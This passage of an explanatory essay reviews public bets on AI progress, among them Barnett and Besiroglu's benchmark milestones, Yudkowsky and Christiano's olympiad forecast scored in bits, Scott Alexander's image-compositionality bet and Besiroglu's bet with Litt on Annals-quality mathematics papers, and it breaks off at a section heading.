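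Another commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that money could change hands even if nobody changed his mind. If two people agree on 50%, but one privately thinks 90% and the other 45%, the average of their honest reports is 67.5% from the first day. Without any news, the more confident person would collect $175 from a $1,000 pot. Besiroglu answered that whoever gets the better odds in any bet can expect to gain more, which is true. But the payment then reflects the odds they originally agreed on, and an observer could easily mistake it for evidence about AI. The procedure was never used here, because Barnett and Besiroglu had both conceded before the first two-year period would have ended in April 2024.

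### Who accepted, and what the critics said

Two people took the bets. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 bet. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 bet, so to break even he needed a 75% chance that at least two milestones would happen by then. He had first proposed twice those sums. When another reader suggested that he should ask for his money in advance, as Yudkowsky had with Caplan, he replied that he was not betting on a catastrophe before 2030, only on "frightening progress" towards one.

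Barnett told readers that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. It could still make sense for him to offer it, because if he had a 40% chance of winning, he would gain $300 on average (0.4 × 1,500 − 0.6 × 500).

Several critics thought that the bets did not test the claim they were meant to answer. The retracted post had put the chance of dangerous AI at just over 30%, but accepting either bet made sense only for someone who put the chance of two milestones at 50% or 75%, depending on the bet. One critic wrote that he roughly agreed with the post and would also refuse the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so a person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He was right about that, but nothing in the post implied a figure as high as 75%. Most people who agreed with the post could refuse the bets without contradicting themselves,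 just as Scarborough could refuse Silver's even-money bet. A closer test would have let them risk $30 to win $70 on something nearer to dangerous AI.

Another critic argued that the offer seemed to concede the argument, because anyone who gave even odds that AI would pass tests like these by 2026 already had short AI timelines. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He wrote that AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and that each time researchers had replaced them with harder ones. He had chosen benchmarks because they seemed neutral, since people who expected AI to improve itself suddenly into superintelligence and people who expected it to take over jobs gradually both thought high scores would come first.

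The physical milestones had the opposite weakness: AI might become dangerous without reaching them. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while robots still could not wash dishes. A critic answered that an AGI might rule every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes, since ruling does not require physical coordination. Another commenter asked how such a takeover would work and suggested attacks on financial systems, computer networks and computer-operated weapons. The user who wrote the original post had imagined a similar case, a system extremely good at software engineering but little better than existing ones at modelling the physical world. That user thought only two of the seven milestones, MMLU and APPS, were likely to be reached in such a future.

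Barnett told people who wanted different bets or odds that writing good concrete bets about AI timelines was "really damn hard" and invited them to suggest alternatives. He also rejected the complaint that he and Besiroglu had given no argument for their view, saying that fewer people would bet if each offer required hours of explanation. But at a moderator's suggestion, he changed the title so that it no longer told the leaders of a movement what to do. His response answers the complaint well, because a bet doesn't need an accompanying essay unless its author presents it as a refutation.

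A different reader later asked why so few people had accepted such favourable terms, when dozens or perhaps hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines must have seen them, and suggested that perhaps they did not believe what they said. Barnett thought that most of them, like him, had not noticed how weak the benchmarks were. His explanation is plausible, since the chance to win a few hundred dollars several years later gave people little reason to check. The low take-up is still mild evidence that people who then called AGI by 2026 likely did not believe it, since anyone who did should have accepted an even-money bet without looking at the details.

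### Two early concessions

Barnett began to lose confidence within three months. In June 2022 Google announced that Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, had scored just over 50% on MATH, where the best earlier result was 6.9%. Barnett, who had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult test, then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many were routine calculations. He learned that the 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old and small model when he made the offer. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. These were the break-even figures, so he now expected to gain nothing from either bet.

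A reader offered Barnett another bet with a harder benchmark in place of MATH. He declined because he knew of no good replacement and did not want to be careless again.

In December 2022 Barnett published *Updating my AI timelines*. ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could follow long chains of reasoning much better than he had thought. He wrote that he should perhaps have trusted an earlier forecasting model of his, which had predicted human-level language models by 2030. He also cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. His median date for transformative AI was now 2047. He defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or does something comparable.

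By March 2023 Barnett had reviewed all seven milestones and decided that nearly every prediction had been poor. He posted this review around the time OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU, and readers began to say he had lost. One cited a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer as evidence for the $1 billion milestone. Barnett had to explain that the milestone covered the cost of training one model, not of buying a computer, and that averaging 86.4% across MMLU's 57 tests did not mean scoring above 80% on each. He was right on both points, but he did not look forward to years of such arguments.

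Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and offered to pay at once. He said that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Their stakes totaled $1,000, and one of the winners reported that both men had paid him. This winner had accepted Barnett's concession on the condition that he could return the payment if AI progress unexpectedly slowed down.

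Caplan's bet with Barnett began to look lost in the same month, but he chose to wait, which kept open the possibility of winning by luck. Barnett considered that possibility uninteresting. Barnett and Besiroglu had also changed their view of AI by then. Barnett was already betting Caplan that AI would progress rapidly, and Besiroglu later made a similar bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt.

### Which milestones AI had reached by the deadline

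Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost under the written terms, though more narrowly than Barnett expected. Their concessions do not show this, because they were based on a forecast.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in March 2023 | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Scores heading for over 90%; guessing alone gives 25% | Unclear |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems are routine | Probably reached in 2024 |
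| APPS | Incorrect programs can pass the tests | Unclear |
| IMO gold medal | Perhaps easier than Christiano had suggested | Reached in July 2025 |
| Training run | Lost if computing keeps doubling every six months | Far short of 10³⁰ operations; $1 billion unclear |
| Dishwashing robot | Still expected to be right | Apparently not reached |
| Tesla driving | Threshold set too low | Apparently not reached |

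Several models won gold at the 2025 olympiad, as *Hurtling through 2026* notes, though none solved the sixth problem. The questions were new, so the rule about training data was not an issue.

It is less certain that models reached the MATH threshold. In May 2024 Google reported a score of 91.1% for a version of Gemini specialised in mathematics, working without a calculator or code. It generated 256 answers to each problem and a second model picked one, but the terms allowed combining models. The models may also have seen the questions in training. Readers cited a study in which models did worse on MATH problems when the numbers were changed. Others replied that different numbers can make a problem harder, and that GPT and Claude models had shown little sign of memorising when tested on a newly written version of another school mathematics test. Later models scored even higher, so it is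 reasonable to count MATH as reached.

That makes two milestones, one more than the terms allowed. Without the olympiad result, the bet would have depended on the unclear milestones. AI companies usually published only their models' average MMLU scores, which don't show whether a model passed 80% on every test. They had also largely moved on from APPS to newer coding benchmarks. Barnett had written in a comment on Manifold that his remaining hope was that something weird might happen, such as people ceasing to publish results on these benchmarks. In February 2025, five months before the olympiad, that page still showed an 8% chance for his side, although both men had paid more than a year earlier.

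Barnett was too hard on himself about the cars. He wrote in the retrospective that he did not know what he had been thinking, since most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. But Tesla does not seem to have published anything close to the figure the terms required. He and Besiroglu judged robots and cars better than they judged language models.

### Why a list of benchmarks made a poor bet

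The "no more than one" condition made the easiest milestones the most important. If seven independent milestones each have a 20% chance of happening, the chance that at most one happens is 58%. If instead five have a 5% chance each and two have an 80% chance each, it falls to 29%. A bettor who is rightly sceptical about dishwashing robots gains almost nothing from it if he has misjudged two other milestones, and every milestone he adds to the list is another he could misjudge.

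A reader of Barnett's concession pointed out that the milestones were not independent, since better AI in general would help with most of them. This correlation favours the sceptic, who wins if at most one milestone is reached. If each of the seven has a 30% chance and they are independent, he wins 33% of the time. If they all happen together or not at all, he wins 70% of the time. MMLU, MATH, APPS and the olympiad probably did depend on the same improvements in language models, so Barnett's list was less reckless than seven independent milestones would have been, but he still lost once those improvements came.

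The trends available in April 2022 should have worried him too. Barnett later noted that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months. Seven doublings over three and a half years would multiply it by 128, so at constant prices an $8 million run would grow into one costing $1 billion. He was therefore betting that the growth would slow, though he did not realise it at the time. The case for worry was weaker on MMLU. A reader objected that 80% still looked difficult when GPT-3 had scored about 45% and ordinary people about 35%. But a language model's score mattered less than how fast such scores were rising, as Caplan found after giving a model a D.

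Even a clear result on all seven items would have been weak evidence about when AGI would arrive. After the concession, one reader argued that Barnett should now accept the forecast he had bet against, and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused. He said that in two years his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant a system that scored very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant a system that radically transformed human life. Regulation, war or other setbacks, he said, could still delay the second kind. Three years after the original post, another commenter wrote that it had been right and that the people who disagreed had lost their bets. They had lost, but the post's claim was about danger, which no item on the list measured.

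One reader had suggested a milestone closer to that worry, in which an AI company would have an AI write its essential algorithms, possibly with people checking them before use. The two sides would have learned more from this than from a score on APPS, but someone would have had to decide which algorithms were essential and how much of the writing the AI had done.

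## Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet on the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano already had a bet about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) when Barnett and Besiroglu put it on their list. Barnett and Besiroglu borrowed Christiano's criteria for the medal. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

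Christiano expects fairly smooth progress. He argues that when many companies invest heavily in a technology, they make each improvement about as soon as it becomes possible, so an AI that could transform the economy in a year should arrive after a slightly worse one that transforms it over several years. He thinks jumps happen where few people have been trying, and he explained AI's sudden success at the board game Go in 2016 by how little anyone had invested in it before. Yudkowsky expects progress to become more erratic as AI approaches superintelligence, and he thinks a much more capable system could arrive with little warning. If Christiano is right, people will probably have more time to see the dangers and respond.

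### The search for a question

Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano. Christiano thought this was nonsense, and that anyone can find support for his own theory in past events, so he wanted to bet on forecasts. He let Yudkowsky choose the subject and promised to take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts were as good as his own. They talked for many hours over the autumn of 2021.

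Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends, which would take growth of about 19% a year. Christiano offered a milder version. He thought there was a more than 25% chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, with too little time left for four years of growth. Christiano found it unsatisfying to pay out at that point, under rather arbitrary conditions.

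Another candidate for a bet was somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano did not expect that until after humanity had faced the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals, and he assumed Yudkowsky also expected such spending eventually. Yudkowsky's third suggestion was that ordinary programmers, about as good as Mike Blume, would earn $10 million a year. Christiano didn't know how good Blume was, but he did not expect many programmers ever to earn that much. He suggested softer versions, such as a $1 billion training run, which he thought Yudkowsky considered much less likely than he did. He granted that such a result would not refute anybody's worldview, but he thought worldviews are usually "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

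They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled soon enough. Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to find anything he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano only 25%, because the future isn't that easy to predict. A defender compared him to someone who knows from physics that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, but can't say what rockets will look like in five years. This position is coherent, but someone who makes no distinctive predictions about the next few years can't claim much credit for what happens then, which weakens Yudkowsky's complaint about people who are surprised by reality.

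Yudkowsky also proposed that Christiano list many specific things he expected from smooth progress, and that Yudkowsky would bet weakly against the whole list. A critic objected that Christiano would have taken all the risk, while Yudkowsky judged him against a standard nobody else could see. The objection is fair unless Yudkowsky also gave a probability for each item.

### The forecasts

Contestants at the olympiad get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day to solve them. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and the score needed for gold varies from year to year. By 2021, a public challenge already existed to build an AI that could win gold under contest conditions. Christiano, who had competed in the olympiad, at first said that this was well over five years away. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he changed his mind within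 a week and gave a gold medal by 2025 an 8% chance. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, apparently by doubling a Metaculus forecast that he thought was too low.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano set out both forecasts and invited Yudkowsky to revise his. The forecasts covered the contests of 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in one of those contests, but Yudkowsky never gave a figure for that.

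Solving the hardest problem was a more direct test of Christiano's doubts than winning gold. He expected machines to struggle with problems that need an original idea, especially in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. But a contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and some problems can be fairly mechanical. Computers can solve much of olympiad geometry by turning it into algebra. Over four contests, an AI might also meet one with unusually suitable problems. A reader who had helped choose problems for a similar contest thought that a specialised program might have scored 35 points at the 2015 olympiad without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth problem.

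The two men also left a gap in the terms. Christiano was forecasting an AI built before the contest began. Yudkowsky thought the public challenge's requirement that developers release their system's code beforehand was a foolish obstacle, and said he would stand by his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

### Scoring in bits

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet no money on the olympiad, though Yudkowsky has bet money on the end of the world. They agreed to score the result in bits, which measure how much more probability one forecaster gave to the outcome than the other did. If Yudkowsky gave the outcome probability *p* and Christiano gave it *q*, Yudkowsky gains log₂(*p* / *q*) bits on Christiano. He gains one bit if his probability was twice Christiano's, and two bits if it was four times as high.

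If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit, because he gave that outcome a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. The scores are uneven because hardly anyone expected a gold medal, so forecasters learn little about someone else who didn't expect one.

By their own forecasts, both men had small expected gains, 0.05 bits for Yudkowsky (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13) and 0.04 for Christiano (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1).

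The bits can be converted back into stakes. Suppose each man has 1,000 units of play money, and they bet at a break-even probability of 12%, halfway between their forecasts. Christiano puts up 333 units and Yudkowsky 45. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If not, Christiano ends up with 1,045 and Yudkowsky with 955, or about 1.1 to one. One of Christiano's readers worked out nearly the same figures at slightly different odds.

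This kind of score rewards an honest forecast, as de Finetti's betting experiment did. If Yudkowsky had said 32% while believing 16%, he would have gained 2 bits from a gold medal but lost 0.44 if there was none, and he would have lost on average. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky thought the chance was higher than 16% and would later want more credit than one bit, so he asked him to name a higher figure in advance. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

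A bet scored in bits needs no escrow, and nobody forgoes interest on a stake while waiting. But the winner benefits only if other people come to trust him more, and they may not. Christiano at first wrote that someone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won a gold medal. A reader thought 1.05 times was more accurate, given how little work had gone into either forecast. Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

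One bit also looks small next to the differences between other people's forecasts. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and said he would rather have bet on something where Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion. One reader gave 30%. A Manifold question on the medal stood at 58% before another reader bet it down to 40%, though a price that moves so easily is weak evidence. Someone who had said 50% would have gained 1.6 bits on Yudkowsky, more than the one bit Yudkowsky stood to gain on Christiano.

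### The medals and the settlement

In July 2024 two Google systems together solved four of that year's six problems. They finished one point short of gold and took days to do what contestants do in hours. Christiano had said in advance that silver would earn Yudkowsky nothing, because he put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20%, much higher than the chance of gold.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano described how he would judge the result in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer can check, but partly correct answers would not count. A company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or run a hundred separate attempts and report the best.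 He would accept the company's own marking if it looked defensible. He said he would have put the chance of gold at about 10% instead of 8% if companies had until December to try the 2025 problems.

Earlier in the year traders had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 82%, but they lowered it to 45% shortly before the contest. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-medal score. According to the announcement, which *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and three former medallists marked its proofs for OpenAI. Two days later Google announced the same result for a version of Gemini, whose proofs the olympiad's own coordinators had marked. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold.

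Some of Christiano's conditions depended on facts that only the companies knew, such as how many attempts they had made. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such details can change the contest's difficulty enormously, and he declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed beforehand. But Christiano had said he would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt less than a week after the contest and there was no clear sign that it had adjusted its system after a failed attempt.

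Christiano conceded the bet. A reader of his 2022 post wrote that the announcement might not yet meet the bet's standards but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another later reported that the Manifold question had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". The question's rules accepted an acknowledgement from either man, but Christiano's is more convincing than Yudkowsky's would have been because Christiano lost. Some copies of the question show N/A, dated 9 December. They appear to come from a separate version with cash prizes, which Manifold closed because its criteria were too loose. A later copy of that version still lists the main question as trading at 82%.

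Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would work out how the bet settled, and he hoped they would write it up. As of October 2026, no joint account seems to have appeared. Since there was no money to pay, the public record of the settlement is little more than Christiano's confirmation. Christiano's other forecast held up, because the sixth problem was the hardest under his definition and no AI solved it.

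### Five hundred dollars on the same medal

In early 2023 a LessWrong user bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. The opponent was Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded. They agreed the bet on Twitter and borrowed most of their conditions from a Metaculus question, but dropped its requirement to publish the system's code. The question counted only the most recent olympiad, so that an AI could not score well on problems it had already seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed to settle any dispute.

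The user accepted even odds and so must have thought gold was at least 50% likely, three times Yudkowsky's figure, though the user had seen another year of progress. The user called the win very likely after Google's silver medal in 2024, and the 2025 results seem to have settled the bet. Neither side appears to have announced a payment.

The user hoped the bet would make people commit to an opinion before the event. The user thought that once an AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. Several readers disagreed. One expected companies to build excellent mathematical systems that were incompetent at most real tasks, as the best Go programs are. Another pointed out that olympiad problems are known to have been solved in a page or so, whereas a research problem may take years, and the statement to be proved may turn out to be false. People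 could therefore agree about the odds of a medal but disagree about what it would mean, which is common when people bet on a proxy.

### What one bit shows about takeoff speed

The 2025 problems were an especially poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, whose scale for recent olympiads runs up to about 50. The five problems the two systems solved had ratings from 5 to 25. The sixth was rated 50, a level only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000.

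| System and contest | Rating of the hardest problem solved |
|---|---|
| Google's AlphaProof, 2024 olympiad | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 American olympiad (reported in May) | 30 |
| OpenAI's and Google's systems, 2025 olympiad | 25 |

The systems had no chance to show a new ability, because every problem was either easier than ones AI had already solved or far harder. Epoch AI adds that the third problem, the hardest of the five they solved, mostly requires doing the obvious thing. The first was easy for people, who can see how to simplify it from a drawing, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. No language model found the right answer to the sixth. Epoch AI credits the two systems mainly with reliability, because each wrote five proofs without a logical error and had only one submission.

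This argument doesn't justify Christiano's 8%. Epoch AI was asking what people who had followed AI closely until June 2025 could learn in July, and by then most of the evidence against a forecast made in 2021 had already come in. Christiano admitted before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought he had overestimated how hard the problems were because he knew the field, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the subject on which they differed most. The easy problems still matter when interpreting the result, because Christiano had warned in 2022 that a lucky set of problems could produce a gold medal.

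One bit doubles the odds on whichever forecaster did better. A reader who gave Yudkowsky's view of takeoff a 10% chance before the medal, and Christiano's 90%, would raise Yudkowsky's to about 18%. Even this is too much, because the 16% did not follow from expecting jumps, nor the 8% from expecting smooth progress. Someone who expects smooth progress could easily have gone above 16%, and Christiano's low figure came largely from his opinion of olympiad problems. Suppose a gold medal by 2025 was 30% likely under smooth progress and 35% likely under jumpy progress. The medal would then provide 0.22 bits of evidence, and would raise a reader's probability for Yudkowsky's view only from 50% to 54%.

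How the medal was won also fits Christiano's view fairly well. Google's score rose from 28 points to 35 in a year, and two companies announced the same result within days of each other. Some observers noted that the length of tasks AI could do had been growing steadily, and that solving problems that take people about an hour and a half was roughly in line with that trend. But a few days beforehand, traders on Manifold thought gold slightly unlikely.

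Christiano had listed these limits before the result. Mathematical theorem-proving had little investment, little economic importance and almost no trend to extrapolate. Because of the low investment, a surprise there would not count against his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Even so, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, perhaps from 25% to 40%, and of a fast takeoff, perhaps from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, which is one bit of evidence, and the second is 1.2 bits. He said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. Given the limits he listed, his figure for a fast takeoff seems to concede too much to Yudkowsky. He does not appear to have published new figures since.

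A set of bets could have tested the two views much better. Suppose Christiano had listed ten independent predictions, giving each an 80% chance, and Yudkowsky had given each 60%. If eight came true, Christiano would have gained about 1.3 bits of evidence, and if only six did, Yudkowsky would have gained about 1.5. Ten such questions would be expected to yield roughly thirty times as much evidence as the olympiad forecast. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 between two forecasters takes 6.6 bits, or more than 130 independent bets like the one on the medal. Real predictions about AI progress would not be independent, so even more would be needed.

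### The dispute over Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Three months after Christiano published the bet, Jotto999 (2022) argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a LessWrong post, that Yudkowsky was claiming credit as a forecaster without a record to support it. The post compares him to a financial pundit who always warns that a recession may be coming, says nobody can predict when, and reminds everyone of the warning each time the market falls. Jotto999 wrote that a real record requires forecasts that are made before the event, are clear enough that people agree on whether it happened, include probabilities, and are numerous enough to rule out luck or selection.

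The olympiad forecast meets the first and third conditions, and would meet the second but for the confusion over deadlines. It fails the fourth, as any single bet must. Christiano's 8% forecast is no better as a record by itself, but he had been asking for more questions, and in the same argument he said that anyone who criticises other people's predictive record should be willing to make predictions too. He expected to do better than Yudkowsky over a series of bets, and said he would change his mind if he did not. Yudkowsky's side could answer that Yudkowsky had eventually agreed to a bet and had spent many hours trying to find others.

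Another of Yudkowsky's defenders thought Jotto999 held the radical opinion that forecasts should replace opinions, and was applying that standard to one person when almost nobody in the field met it. A second argued that Yudkowsky's writing and the community he built have value even if he never enters a forecasting contest, and a third that sites that award only points require a lot of work for very little reward. The first defender is right that few people meet the standard. But that doesn't help someone who claims to have predicted well, because he can either supply the forecasts behind that claim or stop making it.

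Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used Yudkowsky's older forecasts to criticise the idea of deferring to him in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the worry about AI, and came away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. He acknowledged that the post did not explain how he had found his examples, and that this mattered for judging how representative they were. One of Yudkowsky's defenders complained that critics who had demanded numbers accepted anecdotes as soon as these supported their side. The reply was that Garfinkel's examples were not a formal record either, but that people could still question how well most pundits had predicted without being able to score them formally.

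## Bets on tasks that someone must judge

People who bet on whether AI can produce good pictures, research papers or novels need somebody to decide what counts as good. People who bet on the mathematics olympiad can rely on its coordinators, who mark each answer out of seven, and on the published score for gold. The blogger Scott Alexander's bet on pictures had an outside judge. The mathematician Daniel Litt judges his own bet on research papers, and Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have left theirs to a panel that they will choose together.

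### Five pictures

In June 2022 Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was trying out DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It made attractive pictures but mixed up the parts of a description. When he wanted an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick could end up on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means combining parts in the way a sentence describes. Alexander expected a few months of ordinary progress to solve most of this. A commenter called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would take something like human-level AI.

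*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet with Vitor. On 1 June 2025, they would enter five descriptions into the best image model then available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten pictures from each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three descriptions, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Otherwise he would pay Vitor $100. If they disagreed, Gwern would decide.

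Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. Google had let him try its model Imagen, which would not draw people, so he replaced them with robots. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* he counted three successes, including a robot he accepted as a farmer because it wore a little hat. His readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of its raters judge each picture. Only the cat in a top hat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. Chen's company also showed people the pictures without the descriptions and asked them to guess what the model had been told to draw. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a fox wearing lipstick. This test is stricter and better than Alexander's, because people who know what a picture should show tend to see it. Alexander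 withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

| Scene | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander's score) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI's score) | DALL·E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
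| Digital art: child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert | Yes | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, but none did. Chen (2024) reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL·E 3 had never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth, and that all fifty pictures from Midjourney had failed. Anyone forecasting a bet like this has to predict how strict the judge will be as well as how good the models will get. Users of one prediction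 market insulted Chen over the verdict, although he had no money at stake.

In late 2024 the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five. Alexander gave three to a set of Imagen 3 pictures from that December. Three was enough to win, but he could not reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander asks Vitor for the $100 at the end of his post, which does not record a payment.

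The terms were precise, but a model could have met them without being reliable. A model that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one good picture in ten attempts, and so a 77% chance of passing at least three scenes out of five. DALL·E 3 passed the farmer scene with two good pictures out of ten, but GPT-4o did not need such a lenient rule.

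Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, raised a different objection in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won but disputed the implication of Alexander's first sentence that AI had mastered compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so AI companies could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a row of characters including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander's post shows GPT-4o getting another complicated scene wrong, though he considers the remaining gap between AI and people one of degree.

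Marcus is right that five descriptions cannot establish a general ability. His suspicion about training data is less convincing, because GPT-4o also correctly drew a new scene he tried of about the same difficulty, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The model had apparently become better at scenes of that size in general, but it still failed at more crowded ones.

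He offered Alexander a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This test favours the sceptic, who can keep trying until something goes wrong. If a model draws 99% of scenes correctly, someone who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A fairer bet would have an outsider write perhaps fifty new descriptions on the closing day, with the pass mark agreed years earlier.

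### A bettor as judge

AI companies can't train a model on the answers to a bet that has no fixed questions. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had conceded the benchmark bets he and Barnett made, bet Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto, that by March 2030 the best AI models would be able to write top-quality papers in number theory. The papers must be as good as those that *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, was publishing in 2025. The AI must do the research without detailed mathematical guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu 2025), on Manifold, sets out his side.

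Litt, who judges the bet, gave Besiroglu odds of 3:1, risking three dollars to win one. At those odds, both would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding.

The two men describe the standard slightly differently. Litt has referred to papers comparable to "the best few papers published in 2025", while a trader on the Manifold page estimated that the journal publishes around forty papers a year, so Litt's standard may be harder to meet. In comments on the same page, Litt said that the AI would have to produce such papers repeatedly, because the bet was a proxy for whether the best models were better than top mathematicians at research. He made an exception for a single achievement as large as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove for over 150 years. The $100,000 was a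 rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper.

The trader who had estimated forty papers a year used that figure to show how hard the repeatability requirement would be to meet. At $100,000 each, a year of the journal's papers would cost $4 million, and a large AI company could buy a hundred times as many. The trader concluded that a win for Besiroglu would mean AI was already improving explosively. Another trader answered that an AI could get into the journal just by disproving a conjecture. An AI might therefore do excellent work of one kind and still be far from replacing mathematicians. Litt said he was not sure how to judge a model that was great at some parts of number theory and poor at others. He hoped the result would be more obvious than that, but planned to give Besiroglu the win if it was unclear.

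A judge who is also a bettor has a reason to be harsh. Litt would lose three times as much as he could win, and no one can overrule him. Caplan also judges his own exam bet and his later bet with Karnofsky, but Barnett can appeal to another economist about the exams. Besiroglu is relying on Litt's reputation and his promise about unclear cases. Both give him good protection, since other mathematicians publish their own opinions of AI proofs, and an obviously unfair verdict would embarrass Litt in front of them.

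Few people can both recognise an outstanding paper in number theory and follow AI closely, so an outsider might know less than Litt. Other bettors have chosen him to judge bets in which he has no stake. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Michael Druggan's account of a $1,000 bet at even odds. Druggan wins if Litt says on 31 December 2030 that AI has generated interesting mathematical research, and loses if he says it has not. The bettors did not need to define "interesting", because Litt only has to answer the question. Druggan will very probably win, because Litt already finds some AI results impressive, according to *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a summary of an interview with an investor.

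### Litt's change of mind

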